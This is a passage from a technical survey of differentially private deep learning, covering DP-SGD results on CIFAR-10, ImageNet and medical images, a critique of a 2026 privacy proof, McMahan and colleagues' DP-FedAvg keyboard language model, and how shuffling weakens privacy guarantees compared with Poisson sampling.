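|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | – |
| 2 | 95% | 67% |
| 4 | – | 70% |
| 8 | 97% | 73% |
| No privacy | 98.3% | 80% |

In Abadi and colleagues' experiments at ε = 8, private training lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on MNIST and about 7 on CIFAR-10. They did not explain the difference. Heavier noise on each parameter can't be the reason, because the noise on the averaged gradient, relative to the clipping norm, was less than half as large on CIFAR-10 (noise multiplier 6, lots of 4,000) as on MNIST (noise multiplier 2, lots of 600).

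A weaker gradient signal is the likelier cause. MNIST digits are centered and consist of a few strokes, so a given pixel means roughly the same thing from one image to the next. A cat in a photograph can be anywhere in the frame, in any pose and against any background. The gradients from two cat pictures therefore have less in common, and their average is smaller relative to the added noise. A lot size of 600 images, which worked well for MNIST, gave poor results on CIFAR-10. A harder task also takes more training steps, and each step uses up privacy budget.

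The CIFAR-10 results were also partly due to the pretrained layers. In early 2022, the best network trained privately on CIFAR-10 alone still reached only 71.7% accuracy, at ε = 7.5.

### Bounded activations and hand-made features

One early improvement came from changing the activation function, the simple formula that each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged, so the values inside the network can grow large. The gradient for a weight is the value coming into that weight multiplied by an error signal from the output, so larger values produce larger gradients, and clipping discards more of them. In 2021, Nicolas Papernot and co-workers proposed replacing ReLU with bounded functions such as tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. This keeps the gradients smaller, so they lose less to clipping while the noise stays the same. Their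 networks reached 98.1% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 2.93 and 66.2% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 7.53.

In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh replaced learned visual features with a ScatterNet, which passes each image through a fixed set of wavelets, small wave patterns of different sizes and orientations. Mathematicians designed these wavelets in advance, so the features don't depend on the training data and use none of the privacy budget. DP-SGD only has to train a small classifier on top of them. This takes few steps, so each step needs less noise for the same ε.

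Classifiers trained privately on handcrafted features reached 60.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 69.3% at ε = 3. Friedrich Dörmann and co-workers, who trained a whole network privately, needed ε = 7.42 to reach 70.1%. However, even without noise, classifiers built on handcrafted features reach only 71% to 74%, because the features can't adapt to the images.

### Large networks and averaged copies

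In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) found that large networks can be suitable for private training. Many researchers had concluded the opposite, because the norm of the noise that DP-SGD adds grows with the number of parameters. The team used a 40-layer Wide-ResNet, a standard image network that reaches over 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in ordinary training. Their first private version reached 50.8% at ε = 8. They then made five changes, one after another, and measured accuracy on held-out images.

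| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 50.8% |
| Group normalization | 66.3% |
| Batches of 4,096 instead of 256 | 70.0% |
| Weight standardization | 71.2% |
| Averaging over 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% |
| Averaging parameters over time | 79.7% |

The largest gain came from replacing batch normalization, which deep image networks normally rely on. Batch normalization rescales the values inside the network using statistics of the whole batch, so each image's gradient depends on the other images and clipping no longer limits what one image can change. De and colleagues had to remove it, but deep networks train badly without a substitute. They used group normalization, which rescales the values within a single image and so keeps the images separate, and weight standardization, which similarly rescales the weights. Both help the network learn more from each step, which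 matters when the privacy budget limits the number of steps.

Larger batches (which Abadi and colleagues call lots) help by lowering the ratio of noise to batch size. With batches of 4,096 and a smaller network, the best noise multiplier was about 3, which allowed about 2,500 steps. Training with more noise for more steps gave a worse model, as did training with less noise for fewer steps.

Averaging over altered copies requires some care. In ordinary training, engineers show a network a randomly cropped or mirrored version of each image, so that it learns to ignore such changes. With DP-SGD, using one altered copy per image lowered accuracy, which De and colleagues attribute to the extra randomness in the gradients. Using many copies would reduce this randomness, but if each copy had its own clipped gradient, sixteen copies could change the sum by up to 16C, and the noise would have to be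 sixteen times as large. They therefore average over the K copies first and clip the result:

clip( (1/K) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) )

where g₁ to g_K are the gradients of the copies and clip is the usual scaling down to length C. One image can still change the sum by at most C, so the extra copies cost no privacy.

For example, with a clipping norm of C = 1, two differently cropped copies of one picture might have gradients (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), which average to (0.8, 0). Averaging cancels the second entry, which depended only on the cropping, and keeps the part common to both copies in full.

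Averaging the parameters over training steps adds no privacy loss. The privacy guarantee already covers an attacker who sees the parameters after every step, so a running average of them is post-processing. Because the noise in successive steps is independent, part of it cancels in the average.

With batches of 16,384 and 32 copies per image, the 40-layer network reached 81.4% on the official test images at ε = 8. A 16-layer network reached 79.5%, so the extra parameters helped even though they increased the total noise. At ε = 1 the 40-layer network reached 56.4%, still below the result with hand-made features. De and colleagues did not count the privacy loss from tuning their settings. For a 50-layer network, one private training step with 1,024 images took about nine times as long as an ordinary one.

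### A better starting point

A network that starts from random parameters has to learn basic visual features early in training, when noise does the most harm. In *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*, Tang, Panda and colleagues (2023) first trained the network on synthetic images, to give it a better starting point without using anyone's pictures. The images came from an untrained StyleGAN, an image generator, and consisted of abstract shapes and textures. The network learned to give similar features to two distorted versions of the same image and different features to different images. This taught it to ignore cropping and changes of colour, which is useful for photographs too.

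They then trained on CIFAR-10 in two stages. They first used a small part of the privacy budget to train only the final layer, which has few parameters and learns quickly. They used the rest to train the whole network, so that its features could adapt to real photographs. This reached 72.3% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 69.0% without the first stage.

Pretraining helped far more with noise than without. Tang and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by 2.7 points in ordinary training and by 12.5 points at the noise level for ε = 1. Training only the final layer gave 57.1% accuracy at ε = 0.1, about what De and colleagues had needed ε = 1 to reach. But this method could not exceed 74.05% even without noise.

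Pretraining on real photographs gives private training a much better start. De and colleagues pretrained a network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, then trained it on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD.

| Method | Outside images | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abadi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | – | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | none | 60.3% | 67.2% | – | – |
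| De and colleagues, 40 layers | none | 56.4% | 65.9% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| Tang and colleagues | generated at random | 72.3% | 77.3% | 81.9% | 85.3% |
| De and colleagues, pretrained | ImageNet | 94.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 96.7% |

The contrast is larger on ImageNet. A 50-layer network trained privately from random parameters reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8. De and colleagues pretrained a larger network on JFT-4B, a collection of 4 billion labelled images, and used DP-SGD only for its final layer. That network reached 83.8% at ε = 0.5 and 86.7% at ε = 8, compared with 88.5% without privacy. Because the other layers were fixed, the researchers could compute each image's features once and store them. Training the last layer then took so little computation that they could use batches of 262,144 images, about a fifth of the training set. With batches that large, the noise on each average gradient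 was tiny.

### Whose images are public?

The 83.8% result comes with a privacy guarantee for the ImageNet training images but not for the 4 billion images in JFT-4B. That dataset is an internal Google collection, but it counts as "public" in this literature, where the word means that the researchers chose not to protect the data.

Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini objected to public pretraining in a position paper, *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*. They argued, among other things, that people may have posted an image or a text for one purpose without agreeing to its use for another, or that someone else may have posted it without asking them. A developer who calls a model private because its last training stage used DP-SGD may mislead the people whose data went into the first stage. The phone number that GPT-2 reproduced came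 from a web page of this kind.

The other argument is that good results on CIFAR-10 after pretraining on ImageNet may be weak evidence of how well private training would work for hospitals and banks, which have the strongest reasons to want differential privacy. Both datasets consist of photographs of everyday objects, so a network pretrained on one has already learned most of what it needs for the other. Hospitals and banks hold images and records that look quite different.

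De and colleagues had already acknowledged that pretraining on a dataset containing sensitive data may create new privacy risks. They also removed all copies and near-copies of ImageNet images from JFT-4B, because otherwise the "private" images would also have been used in pretraining, which had no privacy protection. In an earlier version, they had checked one of their collections only against the ImageNet validation images, not the training images, and had to repeat the experiments. Removing the duplicates preserves the privacy guarantee for ImageNet but does not protect the people pictured in the rest of JFT-4B.

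In 2023 Leonard Berrada, De and co-workers tested the second argument by pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet and then training privately on chest X-rays, which look nothing like ImageNet's photographs. They measured AUC, here the chance that the model ranks a random image with a disease above one without it. It was 86.3% at ε = 1 and 89.2% at ε = 8, compared with 93.7% for the best model without privacy. So pretraining can help even when the private images look quite different from the public ones, at least with X-rays.

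### The benchmark on medical images

In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this progress holds outside CIFAR-10. They used CheXpert, which has 224,316 chest X-rays labeled for five conditions, and EyePACS, which has retinal photographs (35,126 of them for training) graded by the severity of diabetic eye damage.

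A large network pretrained on 2 billion captioned web images scored 99.75% on CIFAR-10 without any further training, which amounts to ε = 0. The same network scored 59.1% on X-rays and 50.7% on retinal images, where guessing would score 50%. A method that allows web pretraining can therefore score very well on CIFAR-10 without learning anything from the private data.

The table gives their AUCs as percentages. The Wide-ResNet is the type De and colleagues used, and the web-pretrained network is the one from the previous test, with a small private classifier on top.

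| Images | Network | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | Hand-made features | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| X-rays | Wide-ResNet from scratch | 76.9 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| X-rays | Wide-ResNet pretrained on ImageNet | 78.5 | 79.4 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.6 |
| X-rays | Web-pretrained | 80.6 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| Retinas | Hand-made features | 63.7 | 66.4 | 66.6 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
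| Retinas | Wide-ResNet from scratch | 55.5 | 56.5 | 57.1 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| Retinas | Wide-ResNet pretrained on ImageNet | 69.3 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| Retinas | Web-pretrained | 65.5 | 70.3 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 73.4 |

Tramèr and Boneh's finding carried over to both datasets, where hand-made features beat the Wide-ResNet at every ε when no outside images were used. Pretraining also helped, but the best kind depended on the task. The web-pretrained network was best on X-rays up to ε = 5, while the network pretrained on ImageNet was far ahead on retinas from ε = 3 onwards. Classifiers using features learned from random images, an idea from Tang and colleagues, beat the simplest classifier using hand-made features on retinas but did worse on X-rays.

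The recipe that had taken De and colleagues from 50.8% to 79.7% was less reliable on medical images. At ε = 3, Mokhtari and colleagues found that normalization usually helped, and on retinas it raised the AUC of one network with hand-made features from 57.1% to 66.4%. Larger batches helped in 80% of the experiments on X-rays but not on retinas. Mokhtari and colleagues trained for 20 epochs, so on the small retinal dataset, raising the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096 cuts the number of steps from about 690 to about 170, which is probably too few. Averaging over altered copies of each image, which added seven points on CIFAR-10, never added more than about 0.4 points on X-rays and generally lowered results on retinas. Averaging parameters helped only sometimes. These tests used four or eight copies per image, while De and colleagues had used sixteen or more, so the recipe might do better with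 more computation.

The privacy unit in this benchmark is one image, but the 64,540 patients have about three and a half X-rays each on average. Under the rule for groups of records, a guarantee of ε = 1 per image weakens to ε = 4 for a patient with four X-rays, and ε = 8 weakens to ε = 32. Work on medical images that reports a single-digit ε may therefore give each patient a much weaker guarantee than the reported one.

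### The 2026 claim of 83% at ε = 1

In July 2026, Rao, Hawkins and colleagues reported 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 with no outside images (*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*). They compared this with the 56.4% that De and colleagues got with DP-SGD, although Tang and colleagues had already reached 72.3% at the same ε.

The comparison is also uneven because the method protects only the images and treats their labels as public, whereas DP-SGD protects both. Rao and colleagues argue that labels are sometimes already public, as when health registries publish diagnoses. In many medical datasets, though, the label is the diagnosis, the fact a patient would most want to hide. At ε = 4, Rao and colleagues' method reaches 88.17%, compared with 78.37% for the closest earlier method with public labels.

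Rao and colleagues randomize the classifier's output instead of clipping gradients and adding noise to them. They replace the classifier's list of class probabilities, p, with a random list drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, with parameters r·p + α. They compute the loss from the random list and the true label, then train as usual. When r is small relative to α, the random list depends only weakly on p. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, they use α = 3 and r = 0.235.

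The privacy proof wrongly treats everything after the random draw as post-processing. Computing the gradient uses the original image again, because the gradient for a weight in the first layer is an error signal multiplied by the pixel value that enters the weight, and only the error signal is noisy. According to the paper's own analysis, the gradient at the network's output is, on average, the ordinary non-private gradient multiplied by a scaling factor.

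For example, the leak occurs in a single-layer network when one corner pixel is black (value 0) in every training image except Anna's. Without her image, the weights attached to that pixel always have zero gradient and never change. With it, they change the first time her image appears in a batch. An attacker who sees the parameters after each step, as the accounting assumes, can therefore tell with certainty whether Anna's image was in the data, which no finite ε allows. DP-SGD would hide the difference because it adds noise to every weight.

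Rao and colleagues state their theorem for any network with this kind of output, so the single-layer case refutes it. Their CIFAR-10 network also uses batch normalization, which lets one image alter the probabilities of every other image in its batch, but the proof counts only the change in that image's own probabilities. The leak might be harder to exploit in a deep network, but the 82.96% result has no valid guarantee of ε = 1 and should not be compared with DP-SGD results as if it did.

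## The private recurrent language model of McMahan and colleagues (2017)

A phone keyboard suggests the next word best when its model has trained on what people type on phones, which includes passwords, private messages and search queries. Public text is a poor substitute. *Learning Differentially Private Language Models Without Losing Accuracy* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) reports that a model trained on public social media posts got the next word right 2.5 percentage points less often than one trained on text closer to real keyboard use. That is a large loss for models that were right only about one time in six. McMahan and colleagues wanted to train on the private text itself, with a privacy guarantee for each person who had typed it, and they produced the first neural language model with user-level differential privacy.

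### Predicting the next word

Their model is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that reads text one word at a time and carries a summary, called the state, from each word to the next. The state is a list of 256 numbers. For each word, the model looks up an embedding, a learned list of 96 numbers, and combines it with the state to compute a new state and an output of 96 numbers. Learned components called gates control how much of the old state the network keeps at each step, so it can carry information across many words.

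To predict the next word, the model multiplies the output entry by entry with the embedding of each word in its dictionary and adds up the products. A word with a higher total gets a higher probability. Many LSTM models use one table of embeddings for input words and another for predictions. McMahan and colleagues used the same table for both so that the model would fit on a phone. This made the model about 40% smaller and slightly reduced its quality. With a dictionary of 10,000 words, the table still holds 960,000 of the model's 1.35 million parameters.

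### Why the privacy unit has to be a person

Each word a user types adds a term to the loss, so in the narrowest sense a training example is one typed word. Example-level privacy would then guarantee only that the model would be much the same if a user, Anna, had left out a single word. If she types the name of her illness every week, leaving out one occurrence would not hide the illness. Treating each sentence as an example has the same weakness, because she can mention the illness in thirty sentences. McMahan and colleagues therefore call two datasets adjacent if one is the other plus all of one user's data.

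The rule for groups of records turns an example-level guarantee into a much weaker user-level one. If the unit is a sequence of ten words and each user contributes 1,600 words, or 160 sequences, then ε = 1 per sequence becomes ε = 160 per user. Conversely, a user-level guarantee of ε = 4.6 with δ = 10⁻⁹ would require ε = 0.029 and δ of about 3 × 10⁻¹³ for each sequence. McMahan and colleagues rejected this approach as impractical.

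The conversion has given tighter guarantees since 2024, when Arun Ganesh published a tighter analysis of what DP-SGD reveals about a group of records. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used this analysis to compare the conversion with clipping each user's gradient as a whole. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the emails of employees at Enron, an American energy company, with the sender as the privacy unit. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

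| ε | Converted from example-level | Clipped per user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 |

Without privacy the perplexity was about 19, so privacy affected it far more than the choice of method did. However, Chua and colleagues kept at most ten emails per sender for the conversion, although the busiest sender had 5,049, because the noise has to grow with the number kept. Clipping per user needs no such limit, since each step can use a new selection of a person's text. The small gap in the table is therefore weak evidence about people with hundreds of records, as in the 2017 paper.

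### From federated averaging to DP-FedAvg

The private algorithm builds on federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In federated learning, the training text stays on people's phones. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random group of phones. Each phone trains the model on its own text and returns the result, and the server averages the results. Phones upload slowly, so the method was designed to need few rounds.

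Their method, federated averaging, lets each phone take many small gradient steps before sending an update to the server. On 10 million public posts from more than 500,000 authors, a next-word LSTM reached 10.5% accuracy in 35 rounds with 200 authors per round. FedSGD, a variant that computes only one gradient per author per round, needed 820 rounds to bring the same model to that accuracy.

Keeping text on the phone does not by itself provide differential privacy. In a simple model whose inputs are word counts, the non-zero entries of a phone's gradient reveal exactly which words its owner typed. The averaged model may also memorize text. But federated averaging already computes one update per person, so the server can limit each person's contribution by limiting the norm of their update.

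DP-FedAvg, the private version, repeats the following round. As before, C is the clipping norm and σ the noise multiplier.

1. The server includes each user with probability q, independently of the others.
2. For each selected user, a copy of the model goes through that user's text in small batches and takes an ordinary gradient step after each. The user's update is the difference between the parameters at the end and at the start.
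3. If the update is longer than C, it shrinks to length C, as a gradient does in DP-SGD. In the experiments this happened after every local step, so a local copy never moved further than C from its starting point.
4. The server multiplies each update by a weight w between 0 and 1, adds them up, and divides by qW, where W is the total weight of all users. This is the weight that the server expects to select on average.
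5. It adds an independent random number with standard deviation σC/(qW) to every entry.
6. It adds the result to the shared model, and the privacy accountant records the round.

The weight gives users with more text more influence, up to a cap. A user with half as many examples as the cap gets a weight of ½, and any user at or above the cap gets 1. In the experiments all users had the same amount of text, so every weight was 1 and qW was the expected number of users per round.

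The local steps add no noise and do not clip single examples. This does not weaken the guarantee, because each person's whole update counts as one contribution. The accounting is the same as for DP-SGD, with people in place of images. The guarantee protects against anyone who sees the successive shared models, but not against the server, which receives each update before adding the noise.

### Two ways to average

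Dividing by the expected weight looks wasteful when the server knows the weight of the users it actually selected. McMahan and colleagues considered both. With the fixed divisor qW, one more user changes the sum by at most C, and the divisor does not move, so the sensitivity is

C / (qW)

The alternative divides by the actual weight of the selected users, but never by less than a chosen minimum, qW_min. One more user now changes the sum and the divisor, and the sensitivity can be twice as large:

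2C / (qW_min)

Suppose 99 selected users all send updates of length C in the same direction, and Anna joins with an update of length C in the opposite direction. If the sum is always divided by 100, the average drops from 0.99C to 0.98C, a change of 0.01C. If it is divided by the actual number of users, the average drops from C to 0.98C, a change of 0.02C. However, the fixed divisor makes the average too large in rounds with unusually many users and too small in rounds with unusually few, and with 100 expected users the number typically varies by about ten. In the experiments, neither this error nor the random group size noticeably affected training, so McMahan and colleagues chose the fixed divisor, which needs half the noise.

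They also compared flat clipping, which limits the length of the whole update, with clipping each of the LSTM's 11 parts separately. For an overall limit of C = 20, the limit for each part was about 6. Flat clipping did slightly better at clipping norms between 10 and 20, the range that suited the model.

Noise is normally scaled to C, the largest update that clipping allows from any user. In 2024 Hilal Asi and Daogao Liu published an algorithm that adds less noise when most updates in a round lie close together. It discards the outliers and scales the noise to the distance between the remaining updates. The algorithm is optimal in theory if all records come independently from one distribution. Chua and colleagues calculated that on their data it would mostly help only if the updates lay within about a tenth of C of each other, but the actual distance was about C. People's writing varied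 too much for the algorithm to help, at least with the 50 or fewer records per user that the study considered.

### Why long local steps help

McMahan and colleagues also tested DP-FedSGD, which computes one gradient on all of a user's text, clips it and adds noise in the same way. It is DP-SGD with each user's average gradient in place of each example's gradient.

In DP-FedAvg, a user's 1,600 words make 20 batches, and the local copy of the model takes a gradient step on each. The server adds noise once, to the combined result of the 20 steps, whereas DP-FedSGD adds noise after every step. The multi-step updates are also larger, so the same amount of noise distorts them less. In trials, DP-FedSGD worked with a clipping norm of 2 and noise of about 0.002 on each entry of the average, while DP-FedAvg worked with a clipping norm of 15 and noise of about 0.01.

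These figures give the number of users each method needs per round at a noise multiplier of 1, because the noise on the average is then C divided by the number of users. DP-FedSGD needs 2/0.002 = 1,000 users and DP-FedAvg needs 15/0.01 = 1,500. (The paper prints these two results the other way round.) Relative to the clipping norm, single gradients thus tolerate noise about as well as long updates do. DP-FedSGD does worse because it needs many more rounds, and each round adds to the privacy loss. With 5,000 of 763,430 users per round, a noise multiplier of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, ε is 3.81 after 3,000 rounds and 8.92 after 20,000.

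### The Reddit experiment

McMahan and colleagues used public Reddit posts as a stand-in for keyboard text so that others could repeat their experiments. Each post is linked to its author, so the text can be grouped by person. The researchers dropped everyone who had written fewer than 1,600 words and shortened everyone else's text to 1,600 words, which left 763,430 users and about 1.2 billion words. Training started from random parameters.

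They measured accuracy on 75,122 words of held-out posts, as the share of words to which the model had given the highest probability. A word outside the dictionary always counted as a mistake, even if the model had correctly predicted that the word would be unknown. This made models with different dictionaries comparable.

McMahan and colleagues first introduced the changes one by one, with 100 users per round. Clipping at any norm between 10 and 20 had at most a small effect. With noise of standard deviation 0.024 on each entry, training kept pace with the noiseless model until accuracy reached about 13%, and with 0.012 until about 14.5%. As a model nears its final accuracy, the remaining improvements get smaller and noise hides them more easily.

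This suggests lowering the noise as training goes on. Lowering C by the same factor keeps the noise multiplier, and so the privacy loss of each round, unchanged. In one trial, McMahan and colleagues trained for 4,885 rounds with C = 20 and noise of 0.012, then continued with different settings. Reducing C to 7.9 and the noise to 0.0048 gave better results than keeping the original settings.

Noise of about 0.01 is therefore roughly what the model can bear, and whether that gives any privacy depends on the number of users per round. In *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures*, McMahan and colleagues say that a noise multiplier of about 1 typically gives a reasonable guarantee. With C = 15 and 100 users per round, it requires noise of

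1 × 15 / 100 = 0.15

on every entry of the average. Over 1.35 million entries this adds up to a vector of length 174, while the averaged update has a length of at most 15. Training fails long before that point. The conference version, *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2018), lists a model with noise of 0.096 that reached only 8.6% accuracy, compared with 15.1% for one without noise.

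With 5,000 users per round, the same noise multiplier requires only

1 × 15 / 5,000 = 0.003

and the noise vector has a length of about 3.5. The sum of the updates has grown fiftyfold and the noise on the sum has not changed.

Including more users per round raises the sampling rate q, which weakens the privacy guarantee, but only slightly as long as each round samples a tiny fraction of all users. For a million users, a noise multiplier of 1 and 10,000 rounds, McMahan and colleagues calculate ε = 0.90 with 100 users per round, 1.39 with 1,000 and 8.49 with 10,000.

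The main results are for 5,000 rounds, with δ = 10⁻⁹ and a noise multiplier of 1 in every private row. The last column gives the ε that the same settings would have with 100 million users.

| Users per round | C | Noise on each entry | Accuracy | ε, 763,430 users | ε, 10⁸ users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 0 | 17.62% | no privacy | no privacy |
| 5,000 | 15 | 0.003 | 17.49% | 4.63 | 1.15 |
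| 1,667 | 10 | 0.006 | 17.04% | 2.31 | 0.99 |
| 1,250 | 15 | 0.012 | 16.33% | 2.04 | 0.99 |

At ε = 4.6 the private model loses 0.13 percentage points of accuracy, about a twentieth of the loss from training on the wrong kind of text. At ε = 2 it loses 1.3 points, which is still only half as much. These figures favour private training on the right text over ordinary training on a public substitute.

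### Paying in computation

The non-private model reached 17.5% accuracy after 4,120 rounds with 100 users per round. The private one needed 4,980 rounds with 5,000 users per round. That is 50 times as many users per round and 1.2 times as many rounds, so about 60 times the computation.

The non-private run processes 412,000 users' texts, but reaches no more than half of the people in the dataset because random sampling picks some of them more than once. The private run processes 24.9 million, using each person's text about 33 times on average. The extra computation teaches the model almost nothing new. When training without noise or clipping, McMahan and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond 50 or 100 users per round. The other 4,900 users in each private round are there to make the noise relatively small. To reduce the computation, McMahan and colleagues suggest starting from a model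 trained on public text.

A larger population improves the privacy guarantee without more computation. If the 5,000 users in each round came from 100 million people instead of 763,430, the noise on the average would still be 0.003 and the accuracy should stay the same. But each person's chance of taking part in a given round would fall from 0.65% to 0.005%, so the moments accountant would give ε = 1.15 instead of 4.63.

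The sampling rate has fallen by a factor of 131, and ε is roughly proportional to it, so ε should have improved much more. The accountant limits the improvement because its conversion to ε includes the term ln(1/δ)/λ, which is small only if λ, the order of the moment, is large. With so little noise per round, the moments grow extremely fast beyond an order of about 18, and ln(10⁹)/18 is 1.15. Almost all of this ε comes from that term rather than from the training. An accountant that keeps the full distribution of the privacy loss would put ε for this run below 0.1. The same effect explains why McMahan and colleagues' bound for a billion users, with 1,000 of them in each round, rises only from 0.84 after one round to 0.88 after a million. For very large populations, the guarantee was much better than the 2017 method could prove.

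### How far the claim of no lost accuracy holds

The accuracy of 17.49% in the table's second row is an estimate, because McMahan and colleagues did not run the training that the row describes. The figure comes from a run with the same noise of 0.003 but 100 users per round, which corresponds to a noise multiplier of 0.02 and gives no meaningful privacy. They estimated the other private rows in the same way to save computation, assuming that a model's accuracy depends on the noise on the average and hardly at all on the number of users averaged.

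To check the assumption, they trained two models with C = 15 and noise of 0.012, one with 100 users per round and the other with 1,250. The second has a real guarantee of ε = 1.97 at δ = 10⁻⁹ after 3,000 rounds. The two accuracy curves were almost identical over the 2,000 rounds plotted. This is good evidence, and an average over more users should, if anything, be more accurate. But it is only one comparison, with at most a quarter of the users per round and less than half the rounds of the main model.

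The guarantee is also weaker than the paper's wording. McMahan and colleagues write that any one user's data has an "imperceptible impact" on the model and that an attacker cannot infer whether it was used in training. At ε = 4.63, the definition allows an attacker's odds that the data was used to rise by a factor of 103, so a suspicion of 1% could become 51%. The ε of 1.15 for 100 million users is much closer to the description, since it allows a rise from 1% to about 3%.

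The guarantee also does not cover everything that went into the model. The dictionary consists of the 10,000 most frequent words in a separate collection of web pages and message boards. Using outside text adds nothing to ε, and it avoided having to find out privately which words people use. The other settings, such as C and the learning rate, came from trial runs on the Reddit data, and ε covers only the final run.

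The small loss in accuracy is relative to a weak model, which predicted fewer than one word in five correctly even without privacy. It had few parameters so that it would fit on a phone, and much of what people write next is hard for any model to predict. A small model probably learns mostly patterns that thousands of people share, which survive averaging and noise best. The result therefore does not show that a much stronger model would lose as little accuracy. There is some evidence in the method's favour, since the same clipping norm and noise still worked with dictionaries of 20,000 and 30,000 words, the larger of which more than doubles the number of parameters. Accuracy improved only modestly with these dictionaries.

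The users also differed from real ones in that everyone contributed the same amount of text, people who wrote little were absent, and the server could choose anyone in any round. In *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020) describe the 2017 result as a simulation on a public corpus. Their own next-word model was the first at consumer scale to be trained with DP-FedAvg in federated learning.

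### Does noise push the model towards common words?

McMahan and colleagues suspected that noise might push the model towards the most common words, making it worse even if its overall accuracy did not fall. Every embedding receives the same amount of noise in every round, but a rare word's embedding gets fewer useful updates to offset it.

To test this, they took a sample of the held-out text and looked at the ten words that the model considered most likely at each position. They counted how many of the ten were among the 10, 50 or 100 most frequent words and compared the counts across models. The conference version lists the models with 100 users per round:

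| Noise on each entry | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15.1% |
| 0.0004 | 15.1% |
| 0.0015 | 15.0% |
| 0.006 | 15.1% |
| 0.024 | 14.2% |
| 0.096 | 8.6% |

More accurate models suggested common words less often. Neither the noise nor the number of users per round had much effect on how often models suggested common words until the noise was strong enough to lower accuracy. Even then, the model suggested them no more often than a less noisy model of similar accuracy did.

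The test can detect a general drift towards words like "the" and "and". It can't show whether the model has failed to learn a particular uncommon word, because any word outside the top 100 counts the same, whether it ranks 101st or 10,000th. The test also excludes words outside the dictionary. Later studies of rare words found more damage.

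## When random sampling is impossible: correlated noise and phone keyboards

The privacy accountants for DP-SGD and DP-FedAvg assume Poisson sampling, in which each example or user is included in a batch independently at random. Most software instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into equal batches, as Abadi and colleagues did, but engineers can fix this by switching to Poisson sampling. A server that trains on phones can't do the same because it must use whichever phones are available. Training on phones therefore needed a different algorithm, in which part of the noise added at one step cancels noise from earlier steps.

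### Shuffling is weaker than sampling

Engineers shuffle partly because fetching random examples from a dataset too large for memory is slow. Poisson sampling also produces batches of varying size, while Google's TPU chips need inputs of a fixed shape. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) points out that shuffling also lets a developer add clipping and noise to an existing training program without rebuilding it. Shuffling the data but reporting the ε for Poisson sampling became common practice.

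Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated how much ε can differ between Poisson sampling and shuffling. For one epoch of 10,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. Going through the data in a fixed order gives 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no protection in this case. With a noise multiplier of 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

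The reason is that shuffled batches all have the same size. Suppose each batch has 100 examples, everyone's clipped gradient is −1 except Anna's, which is +1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. To keep the batch sizes equal, the adjacent dataset has a blank with a gradient of zero in place of her record. Before noise, the gradients in every batch without Anna's slot add up to −100. Those in her batch add up to −98 with her record and −99 with the blank.

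With her record, the probability that some noisy sum exceeds −96 is about 3 in 100,000, because it takes noise of four standard deviations. With the blank, it takes six standard deviations, and the probability is about 1 in a billion. The other 9,999 batches would need eight, so they add almost nothing to either probability. The probability with her record is about 32,000 times the probability with the blank, so even after subtracting δ, no ε below 10.3 satisfies the definition. Under Poisson sampling, the size of a batch typically varies by about ten, so an attacker learns very little from a sum of −98.

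The dataset in this example is contrived, but differential privacy has to hold for every dataset. The Poisson figure can also be too high. For very weak guarantees, shuffling needs less noise than Poisson sampling, which can draw the same example several times in an epoch.

### Truncated Poisson sampling

Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, showed how to use Poisson sampling on large datasets. Their method, truncated Poisson sampling, gives every batch a fixed number of slots:

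1. The engineer chooses an expected batch size b and a somewhat larger maximum B.
2. Each of the N examples draws its own list of batches, joining each with probability b/N. Many computers can do this in parallel and then group the examples by batch, so nobody has to fetch random examples from storage.
3. If a batch has more than B examples, the program keeps B of them at random. If it has fewer, the program fills the empty slots with dummy examples of weight zero.

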